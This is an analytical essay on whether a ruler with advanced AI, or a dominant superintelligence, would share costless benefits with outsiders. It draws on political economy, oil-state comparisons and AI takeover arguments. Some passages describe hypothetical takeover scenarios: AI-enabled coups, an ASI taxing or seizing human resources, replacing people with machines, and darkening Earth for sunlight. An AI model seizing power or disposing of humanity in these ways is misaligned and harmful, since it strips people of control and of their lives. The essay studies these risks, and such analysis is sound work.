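# Would a Self-Interested Ruler Share the Benefits of Advanced Technology?

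## The question: a ruler who could help everyone at no cost

Political thinkers have long asked why some rulers look after their people and others do not. Scarcity is usually part of the answer. A king who builds hospitals has less left for palaces and soldiers, and the ruler of a poor country has little to hand out. Very advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence, could remove much of that constraint. It could also leave the decision to far fewer people. If one person or a small group could make everybody else healthy and rich for next to nothing, would self-interest lead them to do it?

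Suppose one person controls a vast stock of machines that can do any work people do, including medical research, construction and making more machines. The machines can cure nearly every disease. If the ruler simply ordered it, they could provide everyone with access to a clinic, a good house and a comfortable income within a few years. The ruler's own household would notice no difference, because it would keep all its palaces, guards and laboratories.

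Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that paying every person alive in 2018 a basic income of $40,000 a year would have taken more than twice the world's economic output. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, which takes about six doublings, 5% of output would pay for this. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everybody on Earth an excellent life. That state's choice between giving 0.1% and giving nothing would decide whether most of humanity stays poor, whereas the same choice hardly matters for a poor state, because 0.1% of its output wouldn't achieve much.

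### Ruler, outsiders and self-interest

A *ruler* here is a person or small group whose decisions no other body can overrule. Many actual dictators don't meet this definition, because a party committee or a group of generals can still overrule them. *Outsiders* are people who are neither the ruler's kin nor supporters the ruler needs to stay in power. It is fairly obvious why a ruler would give gifts to a daughter or to the head of the palace guard, but those reasons don't apply to a farmer in a distant province, so gifts to the farmer are harder to explain.

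*Self-interest* is the hardest of the terms to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. If self-interest means satisfying any preference, the two are equally self-interested, since each did what he most wanted. The claim that people act from self-interest is then trivially true, and no observation could count against it.

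Self-interest can therefore mean two things. In the narrow sense, it covers the ruler's own consumption, survival and power. In the broad sense, it covers whatever the ruler cares about, which may include the welfare or misery of strangers. A ruler who funds clinics because healthy workers pay more tax is acting from narrow self-interest, while one who funds them because they like the thought of children recovering is self-interested only in the broad sense. Some motives are harder to classify. A person may enjoy helping because it displays power, and that desire concerns the helper more than the people helped. Such pride counts here as a narrow motive, as does the wish for statues and grateful crowds.

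Very few people are always selfish. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's theory of "predominant egoism" holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then typically when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. Sharing technology that would transform billions of lives, at no loss to the ruler, is the extreme case of a small sacrifice and a large gain. If Kavka is right about people in general, we have some reason to hope the ruler would share it. But people who reach supreme power may not be typical.

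### What makes a benefit costless

A *costless benefit* is a good that a ruler can give to outsiders without a noticeable loss of resources, though it may still carry political risk. Two distinctions from economics help to sort such goods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates both. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others. When Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it. A symphony is *non-rival* because Sally's enjoyment of it takes nothing from Bob's. A good is *excludable* if people can be kept from using it, as a landowner can keep others off a plot of land. A streetlight is *non-excludable* because Bob cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by its light, even if he paid for it.

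Knowledge is the clearest example of something a person can give away and still have. *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of August 1813, compares the spread of an idea to lighting one taper from another, which leaves the first flame as bright as before. Ideas are non-rival in this sense, but the physical things people make with them, such as steam engines or doses of a drug, are rival. A ruler could therefore publish the recipe for a drug at no material cost. Giving away doses would use something up, and it counts as costless only because the ruler has so much that the missing quantity makes no difference.

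The more excludable a good is, the more choice the ruler has about who receives it. Clinics can admit loyal citizens and turn others away, but cleaner air reaches everyone in the city, including the ruler's opponents. Technology can change which goods are excludable. Radio broadcasts were once open to anyone with a receiver, but digital encoding has made it easy to shut people out. A ruler with very advanced technology could probably restrict access to many goods that are open to everyone today.

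Jefferson observed that a person can keep an idea exclusively only by keeping it secret, and that once it is out, everyone has it and nobody can get rid of it. So a ruler who releases the design of a machine that makes medicines cannot take it back, even from people who might adapt the machine to make poisons. Sharing the design is free in the economist's sense, but it may still be dangerous to the ruler.

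### The singleton

The danger depends on whether anyone is in a position to exploit it, and in the limiting case nobody is. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

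The definition does not specify the agency's character or aims. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom even allows for one made up of many separate people and cultures who have come to share the same basic values. Not every singleton has a ruler in the present sense, since a democratic world republic would not, and a dictator with armed neighbours is not a singleton. The case of most interest is a singleton ruled by one person or a small group, with no rival left anywhere.

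Writers on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects, mostly point to AI to explain how such a ruler could arise. Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and this spreads power around. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, focuses on the risk that machines loyal to one person could take over all of those jobs. A second route is that AGI, meaning AI able to do all the intellectual work people can do, quickly produces ASI, which is AI far beyond that level. The first project to reach ASI might then gain enough of a lead to dominate the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) treats this as a possibility that nobody can yet rule out, and its likelihood depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. The question of whether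 such a ruler would share the benefits only requires that the outcome be possible.

### The sharing condition

The reasons to share and to withhold are easier to compare on one line. The following inequality is this report's own device for doing so. It is a piece of bookkeeping, and no one has tested it or derived it from a theory. A ruler shares if

**wB + G − C − pL > 0**

| Symbol | Meaning | Possible values |
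|---|---|---|
| B | The benefit to outsiders | Positive, and in the cases of interest enormous |
| w | The weight the ruler gives to that benefit | Positive for goodwill, zero for indifference, negative for malice |
| G | What the ruler gets back, such as revenue, useful work or praise | Usually zero or more |
| C | The opportunity cost: the value to the ruler of the best other use of what the ruler gives away, including attention and time | Zero or more |
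| p | The added chance of losing power as a result of sharing | Usually zero or more; negative if sharing makes the ruler safer |
| L | The ruler's loss if that happens | Positive, and often very large |

Every term except B is on the ruler's own scale of value, and w converts B, the outsiders' benefit, to that scale. The probability p is the ruler's estimate, which may be wrong. If sharing calms a population that would otherwise revolt, the gain in safety makes p negative and should not be counted again in G.

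A narrowly self-interested ruler has a w of zero, and so shares only if the returns exceed the opportunity cost and the expected loss of power. Philosophers who defend egoism as a moral theory face a version of the same problem. They often reply to critics that an egoist has good reason to treat others well, because others will then cooperate and will not attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism observes that this reply fails when the other party can neither cooperate nor attack. An egoist has no reason to help a drowning stranger who will never be able to repay or retaliate. An outsider whose labour the ruler does not need and whose anger the ruler does not fear is in much the same position.

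If a benefit is costless, C is zero and the ruler shares only if wB + G > pL, so the ruler may still refuse. Suppose the benefit to outsiders is B = 1,000, the ruler values losing power at L = 1,000,000, has a trace of goodwill, w = 0.001, and expects nothing in return. Then wB is 1, and the ruler shares only if doing so adds less than a one in a million chance of losing power. At a risk of one in ten thousand, the expected loss is 100, far more than the 1 gained. If the ruler also expects to get back G = 50, the tolerable risk rises to about one in twenty thousand, so the ruler still refuses at one in ten thousand. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the ruler has a great deal to lose and cares only slightly about outsiders. Advanced technology may raise L as well as B, since medicine that could save billions of outsiders could also give the ruler centuries of life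 to protect.

A ruler may fail to share even when sharing is safe. If w is negative, the ruler dislikes the benefit to outsiders and may refuse for that reason. If w, G and p are all zero, the sum is zero, so the ruler has no reason to share or to withhold and may never give the order.

The condition also shows that hoping a very small amount of generosity will be enough means assuming that C will keep shrinking until even a tiny wB exceeds it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a social planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for meat and very slightly about the welfare of animals. In a poor economy, the planner permits factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. Once the economy is rich enough, the planner legislates against it, and any concern for animals above zero is sufficient. They call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use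 for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The reasoning is sound for the cases it covers. Bostrom and colleagues restrict it to aims that have a little support and no direct opposition, and that compete with stronger aims only for resources. This in effect assumes that w is positive and that sharing creates no danger for the ruler. They also present epsilon-magnanimity as a goal for people setting up the institutions of a very rich future, and do not predict that whoever is in charge will have it.

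Since 2008, writers on AI have discussed a thought experiment in which helping others would take nothing from you and put you in no danger. Someone hands you unlimited power, which you can use with perfect precision and no side effects, free even from the known laws of physics. What do you do with it? You no longer have most of the usual excuses for not helping, such as lacking the means or needing to keep others weak in case they rebel. Doing nothing is also a choice, since it leaves the sick as they are. Distrusting your own judgement and fearing you would make things worse is still a respectable reason to hold back, but about a hundred people die every minute while you think it over.

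The thought experiment is about what a person ought to want, not how anyone would behave. Still, when C and p are zero and other people can supply little to someone who can already have anything, the decision depends almost entirely on w. No real ruler would be in quite that position. Even a singleton has to work within physics, and a ruler who is perfectly safe may not know it. If the ruler's estimate of p is even slightly above zero, a large enough L can outweigh a small amount of goodwill.

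## What a ruler gains from prosperous subjects and loyal supporters

For a ruler with no goodwill, the main reason to share is G, the return on sharing. For most of history, that return came mainly from production, because healthy, educated and safe subjects produce more for the ruler to tax. Rulers have also needed supporters, such as generals and officials, who expect rewards for their loyalty. Loyalty makes the ruler safer, so it strictly belongs in p. This section covers it alongside production because both depend on the ruler needing other people, a need that very advanced technology could end.

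### The bandit who settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Olson (1993) recalls reading about a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy the best form of government. The villager reasoned that the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson, a convinced democrat, conceded that the owner of a country has a reason to keep it productive.

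Mancur Olson explained why a ruler gains from prosperous subjects using the example of China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also used his army against bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because someone else will take it. Villagers who expect to lose the whole harvest plant very little, and soon there isn't much to steal. A *stationary bandit*, who has a monopoly on theft in one area, does better by taking only part of each harvest, since people who keep the rest will go on planting. He also gains by stopping others from robbing or killing them, and by building whatever increases the income he can tax. He has an *encompassing interest* in the area because he takes a share of everything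 it produces, so his income rises and falls with its total output.

Olson and Martin McGuire later turned the story into a formal model, which *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) restates in a few equations. The ruler makes two choices, and the first is the tax rate. A higher rate gives the ruler a larger share of output but discourages work, so output falls. Suppose a country would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces this by one unit. A 40% tax then brings in 24 units (40% of 60), a 50% tax brings in 25, and a 60% tax brings in 24 again. A self-interested ruler therefore chooses 50%, even though this halves the country's output.

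The second choice is how much to spend on public goods, such as roads, courts and disease control. In the model these goods matter only because they increase output. The ruler pays the full cost but receives only the tax share of the increase, and therefore keeps spending until

**tax share × added output = cost**

For the ruler to break even, the last unit of spending must add two units of output if the ruler's share is 50%, or three if it is one third. The invented projects below show what a ruler with a 50% share would do.

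| Project | Cost | Added output | Ruler's half | Does the ruler go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation canal | 10 | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Road | 10 | 20 | 10 | Breaks even |
| School | 10 | 15 | 7.5 | No |
| Publishing a vaccine recipe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The school would leave the country 5 units better off, but the ruler would lose 2.5 and so doesn't build it. Publishing the vaccine recipe adds very little, but it is still worth it to the ruler, who gets a share of any increase. A ruler who could end malaria by giving an order would lose revenue every day they waited. When G is above zero and C is zero, only political risk or active malice could stop the ruler from sharing. This is probably the best purely selfish argument for sharing, and it works for a very greedy ruler as well as a moderate one.

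However, the argument covers only benefits that raise taxable output. A treatment for chronic pain in retired people could improve hundreds of millions of lives without raising tax revenue. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. A rancher has reason to keep his herd healthy while it is useful to him, but no obvious reason to care what happens to it afterwards.

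Even productive subjects may not keep much of what they add. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas, 2011) models a society in which people choose between producing and banditry, and producers divide their time between working and guarding what they make. Under anarchy, half the population become bandits, and everyone gets a quarter of what one person could produce by working full time. A single ruler then hires a fifth of the population as guards, and banditry stops. Output per head rises from 0.25 to 0.40 of that amount, but the ruler takes the whole increase and everyone else still gets 0.25. If the ruler is better than the bandits at taking things, producers are about 40% worse off than under anarchy.

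McGuire and Olson's ruler sets a tax rate and keeps to it. In Skaperdas's model, nothing holds the ruler to any rate, so producers spend time protecting their output from the ruler as well. Peace can therefore make a country much richer without making its people any richer.

A ruler must also expect to stay in power long enough for taxing subjects to bring in more than seizing their property. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last five years gets 50 by taxing it and 100 by seizing it, while one who expects to last forty years gains more by taxing it. Olson concludes that subjects who shout "long live the king" have good reason to mean it. On this view, medicine that gave a ruler several more centuries of life would benefit any subjects whose work the ruler taxed.

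Research on actual leaders is less encouraging. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find in *Political Life Cycles* that the longer leaders have been in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the more of what they hand out consists of private rewards such as opportunities for corruption. This suggests that a secure hold on power isn't enough to make a ruler invest in the public. The finding is still consistent with Olson's argument, which concerns the years a ruler expects to have left, because a leader who has already ruled for thirty years may expect only a few more.

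Subjects can't always make up for what the ruler fails to provide. Azfar and McGuire prove that if an autocrat allowed a province to elect its own government, with the power to raise taxes and build things, that government would do nothing. The autocrat's taxes are already so high that a further tax would cost local people more than they gained from the projects it paid for. A benefit that costs nothing would avoid this problem because it needs no tax, but the ruler would still have to allow it.

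### Paying the people who matter

Unlike Olson's autocrat, almost every real ruler has to please someone. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) assumes that leaders want to stay in office. It defines the *selectorate* as everyone with some chance of becoming an essential supporter, and the *winning coalition* as the supporters a leader needs. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for the next king was 197 barons and the pope. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a vote, but his winning coalition was tiny, consisting of the Republican Guard and his own clan.

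A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts, bribes and protection from the law, or with public goods that reach everyone. Private goods become more expensive as the number of supporters grows. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend on either cash for supporters or a water system worth $500 to each resident. A coalition of 100 generals and officials would receive $1 million each and would much prefer the cash. A coalition of ten million voters would receive only $10 each, so they would prefer the water system. Once there are more than 200,000 supporters, each one's share of the cash is worth less than the water system. The leader then does better to build it, and people outside the coalition get clean water too, even if the leader cares nothing about them.

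A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also easier to keep loyal. A colonel who helps overthrow the leader may find that the new leader prefers other colonels. Because defecting is risky, the current leader can keep the colonel's support with relatively small rewards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that policies that are bad for the public often help autocrats stay in power, and that the few autocrats who concentrate on public goods tend to lose power sooner.

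This argument changes when the public good costs the ruler nothing. The generals object to the water system because it uses money they could have had. If the ruler can provide clean water without spending anything, the generals lose no money and can drink the water themselves. A small winning coalition therefore does not by itself explain why a ruler would withhold a benefit that costs nothing.

A ruler might still withhold a benefit to keep it exclusive. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) explain in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that the theory implies public goods make coalition membership less valuable, since everyone receives them. Suppose a ruler has a drug that adds fifty years to a person's life and gives it only to loyal officers. An officer who joins a plot risks losing those fifty years. Once everybody has the drug, the ruler can no longer threaten to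 take it away from the officer alone. So a ruler may ration a drug even if it costs nothing to make, and the better the drug, the stronger the reason to ration it. This reason raises p in the sharing condition.

Political scientists disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) reported that countries with larger coalitions had better health, higher literacy and faster growth. But large coalitions occur mostly in democracies, which might do better for other reasons. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found that the book's statistical method was equivalent to leaving democracy out of the analysis, so where coalition size and democracy varied together, the method attributed the whole effect to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 33 of the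 book's 70 results lost statistical significance or changed sign. The book had estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest. According to Clarke and Stone, that estimate is more than four times too large.

*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. It ran new tests on 31 public goods and private benefits, and found that coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of them. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced a better measure of coalition size and compared it with eight common measures of regime type. The new measure generally did a better job of accounting for 30 indicators of what governments provide. This also held among non-democracies alone, which makes it harder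 to dismiss coalition size as another name for democracy. These are still correlations, and both sets of favourable results come from people who developed the theory and have a stake in it.

East Asia is a difficult case for the theory. Gallagher and Hanson point out that China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical coalition scores for nearly the whole period the data cover. After market reforms, China and Vietnam grew quickly and greatly reduced poverty, while North Korea stayed poor. South Korea and Taiwan also grew faster than the Philippines between 1950 and 1970, although their coalition scores predicted the opposite.

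Gallagher and Hanson think the theory gives too little weight to who belongs to the coalition. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's reforms, brought in provincial officials who gained from economic growth, so developing the country also rewarded his supporters. They also think the theory gives too little weight to people outside the coalition, who have no say in choosing the leader but might revolt. Between 1997 and 2001, China's state companies laid off more than 30 million people. The government arrested labour organisers, but because it feared unrest, it also expanded unemployment insurance and income support and often gave striking workers their back pay. It invested in schools and roads while restricting freedoms that would have helped opponents organise.

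In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) show that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly imply that leaders with broad support will provide public goods. Such leaders may prefer *club goods*, which a group can share while excluding everyone else, such as a private hospital network for party members. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson question whether the idea of a winning coalition is much use in autocracies without formal rules for how leaders gain and lose power. Until a dictator's supporters turn against him, it is hard to tell which ones he needs.

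### Would an all-powerful AI tax people or rob them?

In the arguments so far, the ruler needs people to produce things or to keep order. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks how much of Olson's argument still holds when the ruler is an ASI far stronger than all of humanity. This ASI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans have. A human ruler with a w of zero and the same power would face the same choice.

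Thompson considers three cases, each with fewer protections for humanity. In the first, governments can punish the ASI for stealing. In the second, they can't, but people can move to a rival ASI's territory, so each ASI has a reason to take less. In the third, which is close to a singleton, one ASI is dominant and people have nowhere else to go.

The dominant ASI can seize everything now or collect a tax in every period. Seizing brings in S at once, but people then produce less, so later seizures bring in only s. Taxing brings in T every time. The ASI's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of receiving one unit a period from now. An endless stream of taxes is therefore worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

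**δ(S − s) ≥ S − T**

The left-hand side is the discounted loss of output after a seizure, and the right-hand side is what the ASI gives up now by taxing instead of seizing. If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the ASI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and seizing is worth 28. At δ = 0.4, taxing is worth 10 and seizing is worth about 11.3, so the ASI takes everything.

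Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He calls such an ASI a "rational autocrat". It would have no reason for pointless cruelty, and if it enslaved people it might give them health care and education to make them more productive. But it would never trade fairly, because it would always gain more by taxing. In Thompson's model, people would survive and the ASI would invest something in its workers, but this falls well short of sharing.

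He also considers an ASI that gets only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on. The ASI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so it might pay for some in advance. If E is what it gains from that trade and I is what it gets by ignoring people, the ASI will pay in advance only if its patience over the short delay is at least I/E. With E = 8 and I = 6, its patience must be at least 0.75. If it can do just as well by ignoring people, the required patience is 1, which no ASI in the model reaches, so threatening to stop work wouldn't get people paid.

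Thompson discusses an ASI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a by-product, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people might pay it to stop. It's hard to see why an ASI that needs nothing from humans would accept their money.

### Is human work worth the upkeep?

The main tax argument has the same weakness, because T is worth having only if people produce something the ruler wants. In a footnote, Thompson defends the assumption that they do by appealing to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can spend an hour either refining 100 kilos of zinc or doing design work worth 500 kilos of zinc. A person can refine only one kilo an hour, but that kilo saves the machine 36 seconds, enough time for design work worth five kilos. The ruler therefore gains by leaving the refining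 to people and using the machine for design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objects that a gain from trade may not cover what the weaker party needs to live. The person who refines zinc needs food, which takes land, water and sunlight to grow. If machines could produce more with that land than the person can, the ruler would gain by taking the land and giving up the trade. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but farmers no longer found it worthwhile to feed so many.

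This objection seems right in economic theory. Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than not trading when both parties keep what they already have, but it doesn't show whether the stronger party would gain even more by taking the other's resources. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, summarise an analysis by Matthew Barnett that supports the same conclusion. If machines vastly increase the supply of labour, capital may become the scarce input and wages may fall. Owners of fixed inputs such as land could take a growing share of output. Unlike machines, humans also have a biological minimum wage, because they must earn enough to eat.

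The disagreement therefore depends a lot on what is scarce. Thompson assumes in a footnote that the ASI's processing power is scarce, so working on zinc would take time away from something better, such as designing tiny machines. That may well be true for a while after a takeover. But a ruler who can keep building computers and robots will eventually run short of energy, land and materials instead, all of which people use.

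Suppose we add one option to Thompson's model and let the ruler replace people altogether. Removing them and installing machines has a one-time cost of 20, and their land and energy then yield 7 per period instead of the 6 from taxing them. A ruler with δ = 0.9 values the extra unit per period at 10 in total, which doesn't justify spending 20. A ruler with δ = 0.98 values it at 50 and goes ahead. Patience, which protects people in Thompson's version, makes the ruler more dangerous here. These figures are invented, and a very rich ruler might not care about one extra unit. But we shouldn't assume that a ruler who plans centuries ahead will keep people for their output.

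### When the ruler needs neither workers nor soldiers

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people mainly because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A government funded by workers' taxes gains from building schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A company that needs programmers offers them good salaries and free meals. Workers with money and votes can then demand more.

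AGI could break this link. If machines can do every job better and more cheaply, companies stop hiring people, and governments collect their revenue from the companies that own the machines. Spending on schools then no longer pays for itself through workers' taxes. Companies also don't need ordinary people as customers, since they can sell energy, computers and land to one another. Drago and Laine call this the *intelligence curse*, after the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people.

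*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation to run. As AI takes over more of the work, the pressure to serve those interests weakens. This can happen without a plan or a coup, through steps that each look sensible at the time.

The second reason to look after people disappears when machines also replace soldiers and officials. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews competing explanations for the rise of democracy and considers how advanced AI would affect the conditions behind it. He concludes that the large-scale automation of labour and growing inequality are the greatest threats, while automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. The Chinese government in the 1990s combined arrests with payments. If arrests had been very cheap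 and reliable, it would have had less reason to make the payments.

In selectorate theory, full automation would shrink the winning coalition to whoever controls the machines, perhaps to one person. The ruler would then need the support of generals and police chiefs no more than that of a farmer in a distant province. This would remove most of the ruler's reasons to share, including the need to pay those officers. It would also remove an important reason to withhold, because the ruler would no longer need to keep the life-extending drug exclusive to secure their loyalty.

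Azfar and McGuire explain that in McGuire and Olson's model, a ruling group that earns a large enough part of a country's income will stop taking from everyone else and will treat outsiders as well as it treats itself. Taxes and neglect would damage an economy that mostly belongs to the group. Outsiders benefit because they too earn money in the market, and good roads and low taxes help them do so. A ruler who owned nearly all the machines would have an enormous stake in the economy, but even a tax rate of zero would not help people whose work nobody will pay for.

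Some of G might remain even then. The ruler may enjoy praise, or want people to talk to and play chess with. These motives could lead the ruler to make life very pleasant for a few thousand people, but it is much less clear that they would extend to billions.

Drago and Laine go further and predict that governments will cut public spending. They argue in part that the money would come from AI companies, and that a country that taxed those companies to support its people could fall behind its rivals. This concern is reasonable when states compete and have limited budgets, but it is much weaker when the ruler has no rivals and gives up nothing by sharing. In that case, the intelligence curse removes the ruler's main selfish reason to share but doesn't create a reason to withhold.

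### What oil states suggest

Oil is a partial test of the argument because it can bring a ruler a large income without much work from the population. Drago and Laine's most striking example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion. In 2024, nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals still in the ground give a ruler little to share or steal, and the country has suffered terrible wars. The example shows that natural wealth can exist alongside poverty, but it is weak evidence about rulers' choices.

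Statistical studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether resource wealth makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such countries may have differed from others before anyone found oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more autocratic. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, whose oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, fits this pattern. But it has no ruler in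 the sense used here, so it is better evidence of the value of existing institutions than of what an autocrat would do with the money.

These studies measure democracy, but an autocrat could share generously without holding elections. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, examine sharing more directly by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and in each, one autocrat ruled for the decades that followed. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the wealth, most people remained in extreme poverty, and infant mortality was still 109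 per thousand in 2010.

So a ruler with a large income that doesn't depend on workers can either share it or keep it. Eibl and Hertog expect most oil-rich regimes to enrich a narrow elite, and they explain the exceptions by the threats that rulers think they face. Oman fits this account fairly well. Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over. He may also have been more generous than Obiang, and a comparison of two countries can't show how much that mattered relative to the threat he faced.

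A similar pattern exists within individual Gulf monarchies. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates receive free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs. Migrants make up most of the population and do most of the work in private companies. Many earn low wages, depend on an employer to sponsor their residence, and have almost no chance of becoming citizens.

Despite their great wealth, these rulers mostly give migrants what it takes to attract them and keep them working, and give more to citizens, who often contribute less to private business. If the rulers shared in order to increase production, as in Olson's account, we might expect them to invest heavily in the migrants. Politics explains the difference better, because discontented citizens could threaten a ruling family, whereas the government can deport a migrant who causes trouble and recruit another.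 Shared nationality and ties between families probably play a part too.

Rulers of oil states still need people to guard the palace, run the ministries and operate the wells, even if many of those people come from abroad. Oil can also run out, which gives a far-sighted ruler some reason to educate the population for other work. The ruler of a fully automated state, whose machines could do all of these jobs and build their own replacements, would have neither concern.

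## What sharing uses up: opportunity costs when resources are vast

A ruler whose machines do all the work has little to gain from sharing, so even a small cost could be enough to prevent it. In the sharing condition, that cost is C, the opportunity cost, which can differ a lot from the apparent cost of a gift. Lending out a field costs the owner nothing if it would otherwise lie empty, but a great deal if the owner could otherwise mine gold underneath it.

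Part of C is material resources, such as energy, land and machines. Sharing also takes some of the ruler's attention and may delay other projects. A ruler who likes being far richer than everyone else also loses something whenever others catch up, even if the gift uses nothing up. Becoming richer makes giving up a fixed amount of resources matter less, but it does little to reduce the other three parts of C.

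### The price of sunlight

The best-known argument about the resources that sharing uses up comes from Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He is replying to people who want AI developed as fast as possible, some of whom claim that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky asks what such machines would give up by leaving Earth alone.

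Suppose they build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light. To keep Earth alive they would have to leave a hole in it. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance d of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight it blocks is

**πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰**

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would never notice the loss. You can't get it by selling him a biscuit either, since he can buy biscuits for less, and comparative advantage does not oblige him to pay your price. In the same way, machines that care about nothing on Earth could do slightly more of whatever they do care about if they closed the hole, and they would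 have no reason to leave it open.

The argument depends on the machines wanting all the light. Yudkowsky expects them to, partly because a company whose AI ran off to the woods with one small solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks an AI with a hundred wants would probably have at least one that more energy could always satisfy a little better.

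Readers objected that Arnault gives far more than $77 to charity. One added that he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction, which is closer to what humanity would be asking for. He may well do so, but only because he would care at least slightly whether the species survived. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that Arnault does some good, but argues that he could spend $77 on anything "if he wanted to", and that whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his having $170 billion.

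Yudkowsky was writing about AI, and some of his assumptions would be false of a human ruler. A person who lives on Earth, or has friends there, won't darken the planet for a slightly larger income. People can also satisfy some of their wants completely. But for a human ruler too, wealth makes a gift affordable without providing a reason to give it. If w and G are both zero, the ruler won't build clinics even if they become a thousand times cheaper.

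His remarks on ambition apply to people too. Some people seem to want very little, but they have never been offered the resources of the universe, so we can't be sure what they would do with them. And anyone who ends up ruling the world is unlikely to be the kind of person who stops seeking more once they are comfortable.

### How little a ruler would have to care

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made the case for optimism a year earlier, in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He guessed that an AI in control of everything would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth if it killed everyone. Even a very faint preference for people to live would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many things, including respect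 for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Carl Shulman, another writer on advanced AI, agreed with nearly all of this. He added that keeping order would also take few resources, since several superintelligent guards for each person would not use much more than that person's body does.

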